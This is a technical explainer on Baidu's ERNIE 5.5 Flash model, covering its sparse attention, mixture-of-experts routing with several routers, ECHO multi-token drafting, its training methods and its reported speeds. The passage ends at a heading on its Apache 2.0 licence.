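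The MLA layers largely avoid this dilution because they attend only to the tokens that the indexer selects. But selection gets harder as the input grows. If Baidu uses DeepSeek's value of 2,048 selected tokens, the indexer keeps 1 in 63 tokens at the longest pre-training length and 1 in 512 at the end of a full window. A setting that ranked 1,000th among 128,000 tokens might rank 8,000th among a million if the added text is just as distracting, and the layer would then skip it. Accuracy could therefore hold up as the text grows and then drop sharply for particular facts.

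### Tasks that depend on exact distant text

Heavy compression should do the least harm when a task needs only the gist of distant text. To decide which of 500 files deals with logins, the model needs only the general subject of each file, and a compressed entry for every 13 lines probably preserves that. Compression should also do little harm to summaries and to answers about a program's overall structure.

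Exact recall is much more at risk, especially when the input contains near-duplicates. A repository may define separate login times for the website, the mobile app and administrators in lines that differ by a single word, and the model depends on the six MLA layers to tell them apart. 雷峰网 writes that these layers preserve the model's ability to retrieve details, but this describes the purpose of the design and is not a test result.

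Questions with several steps demand more of the exact layers. Suppose one file sets the login time to DEFAULT_TTL, another defines DEFAULT_TTL as twice SESSION_BASE, and another sets SESSION_BASE to 450 seconds. The model cannot search for SESSION_BASE until it has found the definition of DEFAULT_TTL. An MLA layer can retrieve one definition and pass it on through the hidden state, and the next MLA layer can then look up the next definition. The model has six MLA layers, so it can make at most six dependent exact lookups per token, and probably fewer in practice. It can make more if it writes out its reasoning. Once it has written "DEFAULT_TTL is twice SESSION_BASE", the next token starts again at the first layer with that result in the recent context.

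Counting may be the hardest case. If a function is called 1,000 times in the repository and each call takes ten tokens, the calls occupy 10,000 tokens, about five times as many as an indexer set to 2,048 would select. No MLA layer could read them all in full for a single output token, so the model would have to count file by file or estimate from compressed entries. An agent with a search tool should use a text search, which gives an exact count at any length.

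### A test on one's own documents

A developer can measure the effective context on the documents the model will read. For the login example, the repository and its documentation could supply texts of 100,000, 250,000, 500,000, 750,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. The longest leaves 48,576 tokens for the questions, the reasoning and the answers.

The developer then plants invented facts at depths of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of each text. Invented values prevent the model from answering out of what it learned in training, and the questions should use different words from the planted lines, since matching words make the search too easy. Four questions at each depth would cover the main risks:

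- the value of a setting that stands alone in a long comment
- the value of a setting among a dozen others in the same few lines
- a choice between several settings with nearly the same name
- a chain of three definitions that starts at this depth and continues in distant files.

If the model finds the isolated setting but misses the crowded one, and the gap widens with length, lost detail is a likely cause. If it fails only on the chain, that would suggest it can find facts but has trouble combining them. A few questions about settings that don't exist will show whether it invents answers.

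The developer also needs a score on short inputs. *100-LongBench*, a paper from 2025, criticizes earlier benchmarks because they don't separate a model's handling of length from its general ability, and because their fixed input lengths hide the point where a model starts to fail. The developer can avoid both problems by asking the same questions with only the relevant lines and some surrounding code, about 5,000 tokens in all, and then calculating

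share kept at length L = accuracy at L / accuracy at 5,000 tokens.

A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% as inputs grow to full length keeps 63% of its original accuracy, while one that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90%. The second model handles length better and is also more accurate at full length. If the developer sets the limit at 90%, the effective context is the longest tested length at which the model keeps at least 90% of its original accuracy.

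Five texts at each length, with 20 questions per text, give 100 questions per length. If the developer resends the full text with every question, the model has to process 260 million tokens. Software that keeps the KV cache between questions reduces this to about 13 million, because it processes each text only once. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for each length is four points with 100 questions. For any one depth, which has only 20 questions, it is about nine points, so a developer who wants to know whether accuracy is lower in the middle of a text than at its ends will need several times as many questions.

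## How 280 billion parameters run at the cost of 14 billion

Nearly all of ERNIE 5.5 Flash's parameters are in the blocks that follow attention and process each token separately. In 42 of the 43 layers, this block contains 512 routed experts, but only ten of them process a given token.

The model does about one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter, so 14 billion active parameters require roughly 28 billion operations per token. Reading the 800,000-token repository therefore takes about 22 quadrillion operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. If all 280 billion parameters were active for every token, it would take 448 quadrillion.

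### One token in one MoE layer

Suppose the token is "timeout", in the line that sets the login time. The attention layer outputs a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers for this token. The MoE layer multiplies h by a learned matrix P to get 2,048 numbers, z = Ph. The routed experts work only with z.

The layer chooses its experts with a router, which holds 4,096 learned numbers for each of the 512 experts. The router multiplies each expert's numbers with h to get a score, which is high if the token suits that expert. The layer then selects the ten experts with the highest scores, which form one of about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten.

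Each selected expert E_i is a small network. Two matrices turn z into two new lists, an activation function reshapes one of them, and the expert multiplies the two lists number by number. A third matrix turns the product into the output. The layer then adds up the ten outputs,

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(z),

where the weights g_i come from the router's scores. Another matrix expands y from 2,048 numbers back to 4,096. Finally, the layer adds the output of one shared expert, which processes every token. The shared expert can learn what almost all tokens need, which leaves the others free to specialize.

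Working with 2,048 numbers makes each expert half as large as it would be at full width. 智东西 reports that this cuts both the experts' calculation and the traffic between chips by about half. Ten full-width experts would use 252 million parameters per layer. The ten smaller ones use 126 million, and the two extra matrices for condensing and expanding add 17 million, so the net saving is 43%. The traffic matters because developers usually spread a layer's experts over several chips, so the chip that holds "timeout" may have to send z to ten others and wait for the results.

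*Multi-View Latent MoE* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Baidu's ERNIE team, traces this design to LatentMoE (Elango and colleagues, 2026) and a more stable version of it to the report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Baidu uses the more stable version, which rescales y before expanding it so that the numbers don't grow or shrink too much over 43 layers.

### Where the parameters are

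Baidu gives the experts an intermediate size of 2,048, so each of the three matrices should be 2,048 by 2,048. That makes 3 × 2,048² = 12.6 million parameters per expert. With 512 experts in each of 42 layers, the model has 21,504 routed experts, which hold 270.6 billion parameters. Each token uses ten experts per layer, or 420 in all, which hold 5.3 billion parameters.

The remaining 8.7 billion active parameters are in parts that process every token. The table's estimates for these parts assume that the shared expert works at full width, that each layer has two routers, and that the model stores its input and output vocabularies separately.

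| Part | Total, billions | Active per token, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 270.6 | 5.3 |
| Shared experts | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Condensing and expanding matrices | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Input and output vocabularies | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Attention, the first layer's ordinary block and small parts | about 6 | about 6 |
| Sum | about 280 | 14 |

The last part is whatever remains of the 14 billion, so the active column must add up. The total column does test the breakdown, and its sum matches Baidu's 280 billion. With only two matrices per expert, the total would be about 190 billion, so the three-matrix assumption is almost certainly right. The sizes of the smaller parts hardly affect this test, because nearly all parameters outside the routed experts count in both columns.

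Attention must account for most of the remaining 6 billion parameters. The 64 heads of an HCA layer produce 32,768 numbers, and an ordinary matrix that reduced these to 4,096 would need 134 million parameters. Over 37 layers, this comes to 5 billion before counting the queries, the gates or the MLA layers, so Baidu probably uses a more compact matrix here.

Each token uses only 2% of the routed experts but 5% of all parameters, because the rest of the model runs for every token. Adding more experts would increase the total parameter count while barely changing the computation per token.

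Baidu's Hugging Face collection shows 286 billion parameters rather than 280 billion. The difference is close to the 6.4 billion parameters in one layer's routed experts, so the files may contain one layer twice. My guess is that it's the last layer, which also drafts future tokens, because a second copy could make drafting easier for some inference software. A list of the arrays in the downloaded files would show whether this guess is right.

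### Why a single router chooses badly

Most MoE models have one router per layer. Baidu found that a single router's scores were only weakly related to how useful each expert was, especially in the middle and deeper layers. This is hard to correct in training because a token's prediction error adjusts only the experts that processed the token. If expert 300 would have processed "timeout" better than the ten selected, nothing in training shows it. The selected experts improve on such tokens, the router scores them higher, and expert 300 falls further behind.

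Zhao and colleagues measured the problem in a smaller model with 256 experts per layer. For a sample of tokens, they ran all 256 experts and ranked them by output size relative to each expert's average. They compared this ranking with the router's using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.12 over 24 layers.

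The size of an expert's output is a questionable measure of its usefulness, because an expert can change the hidden state a great deal and make the prediction worse. A more direct test would replace one selected expert at a time and check whether the prediction improves. The low correlation does show that the router often skips experts that would have produced large outputs for a token.

### Several routers, one ranking

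Baidu's remedy, Multi-Router, gives each layer several routers that start from different random numbers. Each router r has its own list w_{r,i} for expert i, and the layer adds up their scores:

s_i = Σ_r σ(w_{r,i}·h), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The layer selects the ten experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, where b_i is a balancing bias. During training, the software raises the bias for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. Without a correction like this, a few experts could get most of the training, and the chips that hold them would slow down the other chips. If the experts were used equally, each would have processed about 654 billion of the 33.5 trillion training tokens.

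The bias affects only the selection. The weight of a selected expert is

g_i = α_i s_i / Σ_j s_j,

where the sum runs over the selected experts and α_i is a learned scale for expert i.

Take a layer with two routers and four experts, which selects two experts per token. Expert A has been receiving too many tokens.

| Expert | Router 1 | Router 2 | Sum | Bias | Sum plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
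| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Without the bias, Router 1 alone would select A and C, and Router 2 alone would select D and B. When their scores are added, B ranks first, although neither router ranks it first, and A ranks second, mainly because Router 1 scores it so highly. The bias then moves A below C, so the layer selects B and C. Ignoring α, their weights are 1.15 / 2.15 = 53% and 1.00 / 2.15 = 47%.

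The position of the sigmoid matters. If the layer added the raw scores first, the result for two routers would be

w_{1,i}·h + w_{2,i}·h = (w_{1,i} + w_{2,i})·h.

A single router with weights w_{1,i} + w_{2,i} would give every token the same score as the two routers combined, so the second router would double the router parameters without adding a new way to rank experts.

Applying the sigmoid first limits how much any one router can contribute to an expert's total. Suppose two routers give one expert raw scores of 6 and −2, and give another 1 and 1. Adding the scores before the sigmoid gives totals of 4 and 2, so the first expert ranks higher because of its one extreme score. With the sigmoid applied first, the totals are 1.12 and 1.46, and the second expert ranks higher because both routers gave it moderate scores.

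### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a "10B-A1B" model, which has about 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. They trained three versions on 708 billion tokens each. The first had one router, the second had two, and the third, Multi-View, also used the routers' scores to change what each expert receives.

In Multi-View, each router has its own matrix that condenses the hidden state, so the layer has two condensed versions, or "views", of the token. Each expert still runs only once, on a mixture of the two views weighted by its scores from the two routers. In the example above, expert C would receive 70% of the first view and 30% of the second, while expert B would receive 48% and 52%.

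| Tasks | Single router | Multi-Router | Multi-View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (mean of four tests) | 49.38 | 49.47 | 50.48 |
| Factual knowledge (mean of three tests) | 11.33 | 11.71 | 11.66 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 30.00 | 32.86 | 35.60 |
| BBH, reasoning | 36.10 | 37.31 | 35.76 |
| Mean of all nine tests | 33.07 | 33.69 | 34.25 |

ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses Multi-Router, the method Baidu names in its release, so the relevant gain is 0.62 points. The paper's headline figure of 1.18 points is for Multi-View. Zhao and colleagues dated their paper 28 October 2026, eight days before Baidu released Base, so Multi-View may have come too late for this pre-training run.

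About half of the 0.62 points comes from GPQA. Its questions have four choices each, so guessing would score about 25%. With 448 questions in the main set, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gain of 2.86 is weak evidence. Over the other eight tests, Multi-Router gained an average of 0.34 points.

The training loss is better evidence because it averages the error over far more predictions. Over the last 1,000 steps, it was 2.2562 with one router and 2.2505 with two. The difference of 0.0057 is only about 0.25%, but it exceeds the variation between two nearly identical runs, which differed by at most 0.0012. In a separate comparison, a third router reduced the loss by another 0.0006, which is within that variation. All three versions used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the benchmark gains would vary from one run to another.

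Multi-Router also raised the correlation between the routers' scores and the experts' output sizes from 0.1245 to 0.1346, an improvement Baidu calls noticeable in its release. The relative increase was 8% overall and 58% in the layer where the single router did worst. But the correlation rose in only 17 of the 24 layers and remained weak, so if single routers choose experts badly, using two still leaves most of the problem unsolved.

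None of this measures the effect on ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which has 28 times as many parameters and trained on 47 times as many tokens. Baidu says its release uses several routers but doesn't say how many. The change makes sense even if it helps only a little, because one more router would add 2.1 million parameters to a layer whose experts hold 6.4 billion, and the number of active experts would stay the same.

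*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026), a study from the University of Groningen, found a similarly mild benefit in small networks trained on two image tasks and two tasks of predicting numbers from tables. The researchers tested networks with zero to 32 routers, using five random seeds for each configuration. More routers reduced the error on three of the four tasks, by up to about 10%, with little improvement beyond 16 routers. On the fourth, which used photographs of house numbers, having one router helped a lot, but adding more brought no consistent gain.

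Veselý and Jitaru conclude that the burden of training extra routers offsets the benefit, but their routers were networks about the same size as the experts. The objection hardly applies to Baidu's model, whose routers are a tiny fraction of the layer.

Their results also can't confirm Baidu's explanation of why several routers help. In the Groningen networks, every expert contributes to every answer, with a larger or smaller weight, so every expert can learn from every example. A neglected expert can therefore recover, and the vicious circle that Baidu describes should be much weaker. The gains there must come mostly from averaging several imperfect judgements, which may also explain part of Baidu's result.

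### Residual streams, output scores and numbers

Three smaller changes concern how information passes between layers, how the model chooses its next token and how it reads numbers.

In an ordinary network, a residual connection adds the hidden state h entering each attention or expert block to the block's output, F(h). Baidu instead uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Zhao and colleagues explain that hyper-connections keep several hidden states, or streams, in parallel and learn how to mix them between blocks. The model can then preserve information in one stream while it reworks another.

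Unconstrained mixing is risky in a deep network. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has 86 blocks, two per layer, and if each mixing step enlarged the numbers by 5%, they would end up 66 times as large. The "manifold constraint" prevents this. In the published form of mHC, every row and column of the mixing matrix adds up to one and no entry is negative, so mixing redistributes the streams without amplifying them.

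MultiMax changes the model's final step, the output. The model gives each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary a score, and an exponential formula like the one in attention turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose two good continuations have scores of 10 and 9, and all the others have 0. Each bad token is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they get 87% of the probability. Dividing all scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 reduces their share to 0.04%, but it also distorts the split between the two good tokens, from 73/27 to 88/12.

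With MultiMax, the temperature varies with the score. If the model triples the distance between a threshold of 4 and every score below it, the bad tokens' scores drop from 0 to −8 and their share falls to 0.2%. The good tokens keep their ratio of 73 to 27. The model learns these settings in training. 智东西 reports that MultiMax clearly lowered the pre-training loss with almost no overhead, but gives no figure.

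The tokenizer is also new. It uses byte-pair encoding, a standard method that starts from very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair into a new token. "R2L" stands for "right to left" and means that the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits starting from the end. For example, 86400 becomes 86 and 400 instead of 864 and 00, which matches how people write 86,400.

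This helps with arithmetic because digits with the same place value line up. To add 86400 and 900, the model can add 400 and 900 and carry one to the 86. If it read 86400 as 864 and 00, the 4 in the hundreds place would be the last digit of its group, while the 9 in 900 is the first.

### The training run

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For 14 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, that is about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, excluding the comparisons in attention.

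智东西 reports that the training text was mainly web pages, code and long documents. Besides finished programs, the code data included bug reports, proposed changes, reviewers' comments, sequences of edits, and repairs that had passed automated tests. A bug report followed by its repair closely resembles the login example, so Base had seen many such cases before Baidu taught it to follow instructions.

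Baidu trained the model with Muon, an optimizer that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, while AdamW, the most widely used optimizer, adjusts each number in it separately. A proposed change G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ gives the strength of the change in each. Often a few directions dominate. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which gives all directions equal strength, so rarer patterns also affect the matrix. Muon also stores only one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two. At four bytes per number, that would save 1.1 terabytes for a model of this size.

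Muon's drawback is that it needs the complete matrix. Large training runs split matrices across many chips, so the chips must exchange the pieces at every step. 凤凰网科技 reports that Baidu improved the distributed version of Muon to reduce communication and memory use.

Baidu also trained in mixed precision with FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Eight-bit numbers move faster between memory and processor than longer ones, and recent chips multiply them faster too, but they are less precise. In the FP8 format that Zhao and colleagues used for their test model, rounding can change a number by up to about 6%, compared with 0.4% in the 16-bit format BF16. The errors partly cancel out over thousands of multiplications, and in mixed precision the software keeps more sensitive values in a more precise format.

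FlashMask-4, the attention software Baidu wrote for the run, deals with a problem caused by the model's wide attention heads. A chip calculates attention in small tiles that fit in its fastest memory. Many models use heads 128 numbers wide, but the HCA heads are 512 wide, so a tile of the same size holds only a quarter as many tokens. The chip then has to fetch data more often and may spend much of its time waiting. The wide heads save little if the training software can't keep the chips busy, which is probably why Baidu developed the two together.

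## How the model drafts several tokens at once

ERNIE 5.5 Flash drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together. Without drafting, a model answering a single user has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip spends most of that time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. The chip can work on thousands of tokens at a time, as it does during training, so ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses the wait to draft and check tokens.

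### Why single tokens waste the chip's time

At one byte per parameter, the 14 billion active parameters take up 14 gigabytes. An Nvidia data-centre GPU of the H200 generation reads roughly 4 terabytes a second from its memory and does roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second. At those speeds, reading the parameters for one token takes 3.5 milliseconds and doing the 28 billion operations takes 0.028 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The whole model is too large for one such GPU, but using eight multiplies both bandwidth and arithmetic speed by eight, so the ratio stays the same.

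The problem hardly arises when the model reads the programmer's repository. The chip has all 800,000 tokens from the start, so it can use each parameter for thousands of them before it fetches the next. But when the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before.

Speculative decoding gets around this by using a fast method to draft several tokens, which the full model then checks in one pass, much as it would read a short input. *Multi-token prediction*, a tutorial on the technique, says that checking several drafted tokens takes about as long as producing one, because the chip reads the weights once either way. That estimate is too low for a mixture-of-experts model, where different tokens need different weights and the chip has to read more of them.

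### How the check preserves the output

vLLM (2026), the project behind a popular inference engine (software that loads a model's weights and serves requests), explains that speculative decoding preserves the output behaviour of the full model. This follows from the rule for accepting drafts. Suppose the model is about to write the value of session_timeout. The full model gives each possible token x a probability p(x), and the draft method gives it q(x).

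| Next token | Full model, p | Draft, q | Smaller of the two | Shortfall, p − q if positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| DEFAULT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The software draws a token from q and accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The draft method proposes 900 too often, so the software accepts only 0.60/0.80 = 75% of those proposals. It accepts the other two tokens whenever they come up. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to the shortfall, which here always gives DEFAULT. That token therefore appears with probability 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, exactly as the full model requires. In general,

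min(p(x), q(x)) + max(p(x) − q(x), 0) = p(x).

A poor draft slows generation but does not change the output probabilities, apart from rounding. The rejection rate, 20% in the example, measures how far q is from p.

A rejection also discards every later draft token, because those tokens were based on the one the full model replaced. If the software accepts all the drafts, it gets one more token from the same pass, because the full model has already calculated the token after the last draft. Each check therefore produces at least one token.

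### The last layer as its own draft model

Baidu's method, Efficient Causal Self-Recursion (ECHO), drafts tokens with the last layer of the model itself, whereas many systems use a second, smaller model. Zhou, Shang and colleagues describe the method in *ECHO* (2026), a paper from Baidu's ERNIE team.

Suppose the full model has processed "session_timeout" and chosen "=" as the next token. Its last layer has produced a hidden state, h₁, from which the output step made that choice. ECHO then drafts the following token:

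1. It looks up the embedding of "=", the 4,096 numbers that represent this token at the model's input.
2. A small fusion layer, F, combines the embedding with h₁ into a single list of numbers.
3. The last layer, T, processes this list in place of the hidden state that the layer below would normally supply. The result is h₂.
4. The model's usual output step turns h₂ into probabilities, and the software draws a token, say "900".

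To draft another token, ECHO repeats the steps with h₂ and the embedding of "900". In symbols,

h_t = T(F(h_{t−1}, e(x_t))),

where e(x_t) is the embedding of the token from the previous step. The draft skips 42 layers of processing for each new token, so it is less reliable than a full pass. But h₁ went through all 43 layers and may already contain much of what the model needs to continue the line.

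Using the previous section's estimates, a draft step uses about 0.3 billion parameters in the last layer and 0.8 billion in the output vocabulary. Together, these are 8% of the parameters used in a full pass, and most are used to score 200,000 possible tokens. EAGLE-3, one of the rival drafters in Zhou and colleagues' tests, scores only 32,000 tokens, which takes less computation but prevents it from drafting rare tokens.

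ECHO is also a training method. The model learns to predict the next token as usual, and learns to predict later tokens by repeating its last layer. In the paper's experiments, errors on later tokens count 0.3 times as much as errors on the next token. Both kinds of error adjust the same last layer, so the layer that produces the next token is also trained to help predict the tokens after it.

### Separate modules and drafters trained afterwards

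DeepSeek-V3 popularized a different form of multi-token prediction (MTP), which adds a module with its own weights to the end of the model for each additional token. *FastMTP* (2025) notes that such a model is harder to run because each module also needs its own KV cache and the software has to coordinate them all. Developers can reuse one module for several steps, but acceptance is then poor after the first extra token.

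Zhou and colleagues also argue that training on errors in distant tokens mostly improves the module that predicted them, and improves the rest of the model only indirectly. They point out that DeepSeek-V3 was trained with one module and that Xiaomi found no further benefit from adding more to its MiMo model.

A developer can instead train a drafter after the main model is finished. EAGLE-3 drafts one token after another with a small network. DFlash drafts a whole block in one pass, and DSpark adds a light component that lets later tokens in the block depend on earlier ones. These drafters work with models that never had multi-token training, and they take little compute to train. In Baidu's tests, each took between 19 and 55 hours on 24 GPUs. But unlike ECHO's last layer, which is trained on the whole pre-training corpus, they are trained on far less text than the main model, so they tend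 to predict its output less well on unfamiliar material.

### How many drafts are worth making

If a_i is the chance that draft i passes the check once all earlier drafts have passed, the expected number of tokens per check with K drafts is

E[τ] = 1 + a₁ + a₁a₂ + … + a₁a₂⋯a_K.

If the full model has an 80% chance of accepting each drafted token it reaches, drafting three tokens gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95 tokens per check on average. The 1 is the token that the full model always supplies. Drafting seven gives 4.16, and even an endless draft would give only 5. The returns shrink faster when the text is hard to predict. At 60%, drafting three tokens gives 2.18 and drafting seven gives 2.46.

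These numbers overstate the speedup, because each token being checked is routed to its own ten experts per layer, and the chip has to read all of them. If the tokens are routed independently, the chip reads about 39 different experts per layer to check four tokens and about 75 to check eight.

| Single user, 80% acceptance | No drafts | Three drafts | Seven drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters read for the pass, billions | 14.0 | 29.2 | 48.2 |
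| Parameters read for drafting, billions | 0 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Tokens produced | 1 | 2.95 | 4.16 |
| Parameters read per token produced, billions | 14.0 | 11.0 | 13.5 |

On this estimate, three drafts reduce the reading by about a fifth and seven save almost nothing. The real saving is probably larger, since neighbouring tokens often use some of the same experts. Storing the experts in four bits, as 雷峰网 reports Baidu does for Preview, also makes the extra ones faster to read. A real system also has fixed delays in every pass, such as messages between chips, and drafting spreads them over several tokens. Even so, a long draft is much less useful for this model than one would expect from the figure of 4.16.

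### Dynamic Depth Sampling

Training the model to predict three extra tokens takes three additional runs of the last layer at every step. Zhou and colleagues reduce this with Dynamic Depth Sampling. At each training step, the software draws a depth of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and trains every depth up to that number. The average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5,

half the cost of always training three. The model practises the first extra token at every step, the next one at 40% of steps and the last at 10%.

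This suits drafting because accuracy matters most on the first token. If the model drafts seven tokens, a rejection at the first position discards all seven, while a rejection at the last discards only one. Predictions further ahead also build on earlier guesses, so their errors are a noisier training signal.

The 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are from the paper's test models. 智东西 reports that Baidu pre-trained Base with single-step ECHO, so it was trained to predict only one extra token. According to Baidu, Base can still draft several in a row, with higher acceptance than a separate module trained the same way. Preview shares Base's architecture, so it can draft in the same way, but how well it does so depends partly on post-training. If Baidu dropped ECHO training at that stage, the drafts may no longer match the full model's output as closely.

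### What the pre-training experiments found

Zhou and colleagues trained six versions of a 10B-A1B model, the size Baidu also used to test Multi-Router, and compared them on fourteen benchmarks. Training each version on 600 billion tokens took about three days on 192 GPUs. The table gives the mean scores of five versions on each type of task.

| Tasks (number of tests) | Separate module, depth 1 | ECHO, depth 1 | Separate modules, depth 3 | ECHO, depth 3 | ECHO, sampled depth |
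|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (2) | 48.0 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning (4) | 48.0 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions (2) | 41.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Code (3) | 25.6 | 26.9 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 28.0 |
| Factual knowledge (3) | 15.0 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| All (14) | 35.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 36.3 |

The depth-1 comparison matters most for ERNIE 5.5 Flash and is also the best tested. ECHO led by 0.52 points at first, by 0.78 when the team retrained both models, and by 0.50 after twice as much training. Its lead in reasoning and code held up each time, but its lead in mathematics went from +0.79 to −0.73 in the repeat. Much of the lead in code comes from HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, where ECHO solved five more than the other model in both runs.

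Zhou and colleagues also conclude that ECHO keeps improving with depth while separate modules barely do. From depth 1 to depth 3, ECHO's average score across fourteen benchmarks rose by 0.63 points, and that of the separate modules rose by 0.16. The conclusion depends heavily on BBH, a reasoning test on which the separate modules fell from 46.9 to 40.2 and ECHO rose from 46.4 to 50.0. On the other thirteen benchmarks, the separate modules improved more than ECHO, by an average of 0.70 points compared with 0.39. The team trained the depth-3 models only once, so the BBH drop could reflect a real weakness of separate modules or just chance.

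Sampling looks safer because it scored within 0.02 points of the full depth-3 version with half the overhead, although one run isn't enough to confirm that either.

After the team finetuned three of the models on conversations, ECHO's lead grew to 1.61 points with depths sampled up to three, and to 2.10 with depths sampled up to seven. The rival was trained on only one extra token, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ECHO from that of depth. About a third of the 1.61 points comes from one mathematics test.

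None of the six versions was trained on the next token alone, so the experiments compare ECHO with separate modules but don't measure how much either adds to an ordinary model. With ECHO, the training loss for the next token was about 0.004 higher than with a separate module. Zhou and colleagues say this is expected, because the extra task is meant to shape the hidden state more than to lower the loss. Five of the fourteen scores come from an internal Baidu platform whose scoring rules are unpublished, so other researchers can't reproduce them exactly.

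### What the drafting experiments found

The team ran the speed tests with SGLang, another inference engine, on eight H800 GPUs. Every method drafted seven tokens per check. The ten tasks included short programming exercises, open-ended writing and SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software.

ECHO had the longest accepted drafts overall, and its lead grew as the text became less predictable. Its lead over EAGLE-3 was largest on SWE-bench, the task closest to the login example. The block drafters did best on simple code and mathematics, where syntax or a derivation determines long stretches of the answer. Zhou and colleagues present these results as charts, and decoding speed follows the same order as accepted length. They switched off the scheduler that lets DSpark shorten unpromising drafts, which probably slowed DSpark somewhat on the harder tasks.

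In a separate test, ECHO's gains continued at a nearly constant rate beyond the three tokens it had trained on, while the gains from separate modules levelled off. This supports Baidu's decision to train one step and draft several. But the test used grade-school and competition mathematics and short programs, and always took the most probable token, conditions that make text easy to draft. The paper leaves open how far drafting can extend beyond the trained depth, and why sampling up to seven tokens helped only after finetuning.

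### How fast the hosted Preview is

Baidu claims more than 200 tokens per second for a single user of the Qianfan API, according to 雷峰网. At 200 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens of reasoning about the login fault would take a little over eight minutes. 雷峰网 does not state the input length, the number of other users or the type of chip behind the figure.

It also can't show how much ECHO contributes. At 200 tokens per second, the system has five milliseconds per token, or nearly 15 milliseconds per check if each check produces 2.95 tokens. Several fast chips could plausibly meet either limit, so measuring ECHO's contribution would require a comparison with drafting switched off.

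TMTPost (钛媒体) reports a higher speed. Preview built an interactive web page in 136.88 seconds and used about 46,000 tokens, which the article describes as nearly 350 output tokens per second. Those figures give 336 tokens per second, and only if all 46,000 tokens were output. Some may have been input even though the prompt had fewer than 200 characters, because an agent that works in several rounds sends its instructions and earlier results back to the model each time, and many services count those tokens too. At exactly 200 tokens per second, Preview would have written about 27,400 tokens in that time, and the other 18,600 would have been input. The test is therefore compatible with Baidu's figure and is weak evidence for anything much faster. A rate above 300 is still possible, because web page code is repetitive and drafts of it should often pass the check.

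Load can increase or reduce the speedup from drafting. With 64 users at once, their tokens already need about 367 of the 512 experts in each layer. Three drafts per user raise this to about 509, so the chips read only 37% more parameters for up to three times as many tokens. Drafting can therefore save more time on a moderately busy server than for a single user. But at around 2,500 tokens per pass, the arithmetic on the chip described above takes as long as reading all 280 billion parameters. Beyond that point, every rejected draft takes time away from other users. Alibaba Qwen (2026) explains in slides for the machine-learning conference ICML that drafting helps when checking takes almost no extra time, which is no longer the case under heavy load. Its solution, also called ECHO, is to use the limited checking capacity on the drafts most likely to pass.

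A longer input mainly increases the wait before the first token. Eight of those chips, working at 40% of their peak, would need at least seven seconds to read the 800,000-token repository, not counting attention. If a 1,000-token answer then takes five seconds, the user gets about 83 tokens per second over the whole request. The generation rate should fall much less. If each indexer key takes 128 bytes and each HCA entry takes 512, a new token requires reading about 0.7 gigabytes of indexer keys and compressed history, equal to 5% of the 14 gigabytes of parameters. But each user has a separate history, so with 50 such users the chips would read about 37 gigabytes of this data in every pass.

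The same model can run at very different speeds on different hosts. Artificial Analysis measured Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, at 144.2 tokens per second on StepFun's own service and 77.1 on SiliconFlow's. Preview's 200 tokens per second is likewise a figure for Baidu's service, and a company that runs the weights itself will get a different speed. Software tuning also matters. 雷峰网 reports that Baidu's automated research system, ERNIE Evolve, spent about 168 hours optimizing Preview for the Kunlun P800, a chip from Baidu's own chip business, in a setting where quick responses matter most. This made generation 6.2 times as fast as the baseline. The article doesn't give the baseline in tokens per second, so the improvement may reflect a slow starting point as much as a fast final speed.

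## What the licence allows and what was left unpublished

A company that downloads Preview may run it, change it and sell it under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence from 2004. Baidu wrote its own licence for Base. The difference matters most to companies that want to train the model further, because they can start from either one.

### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

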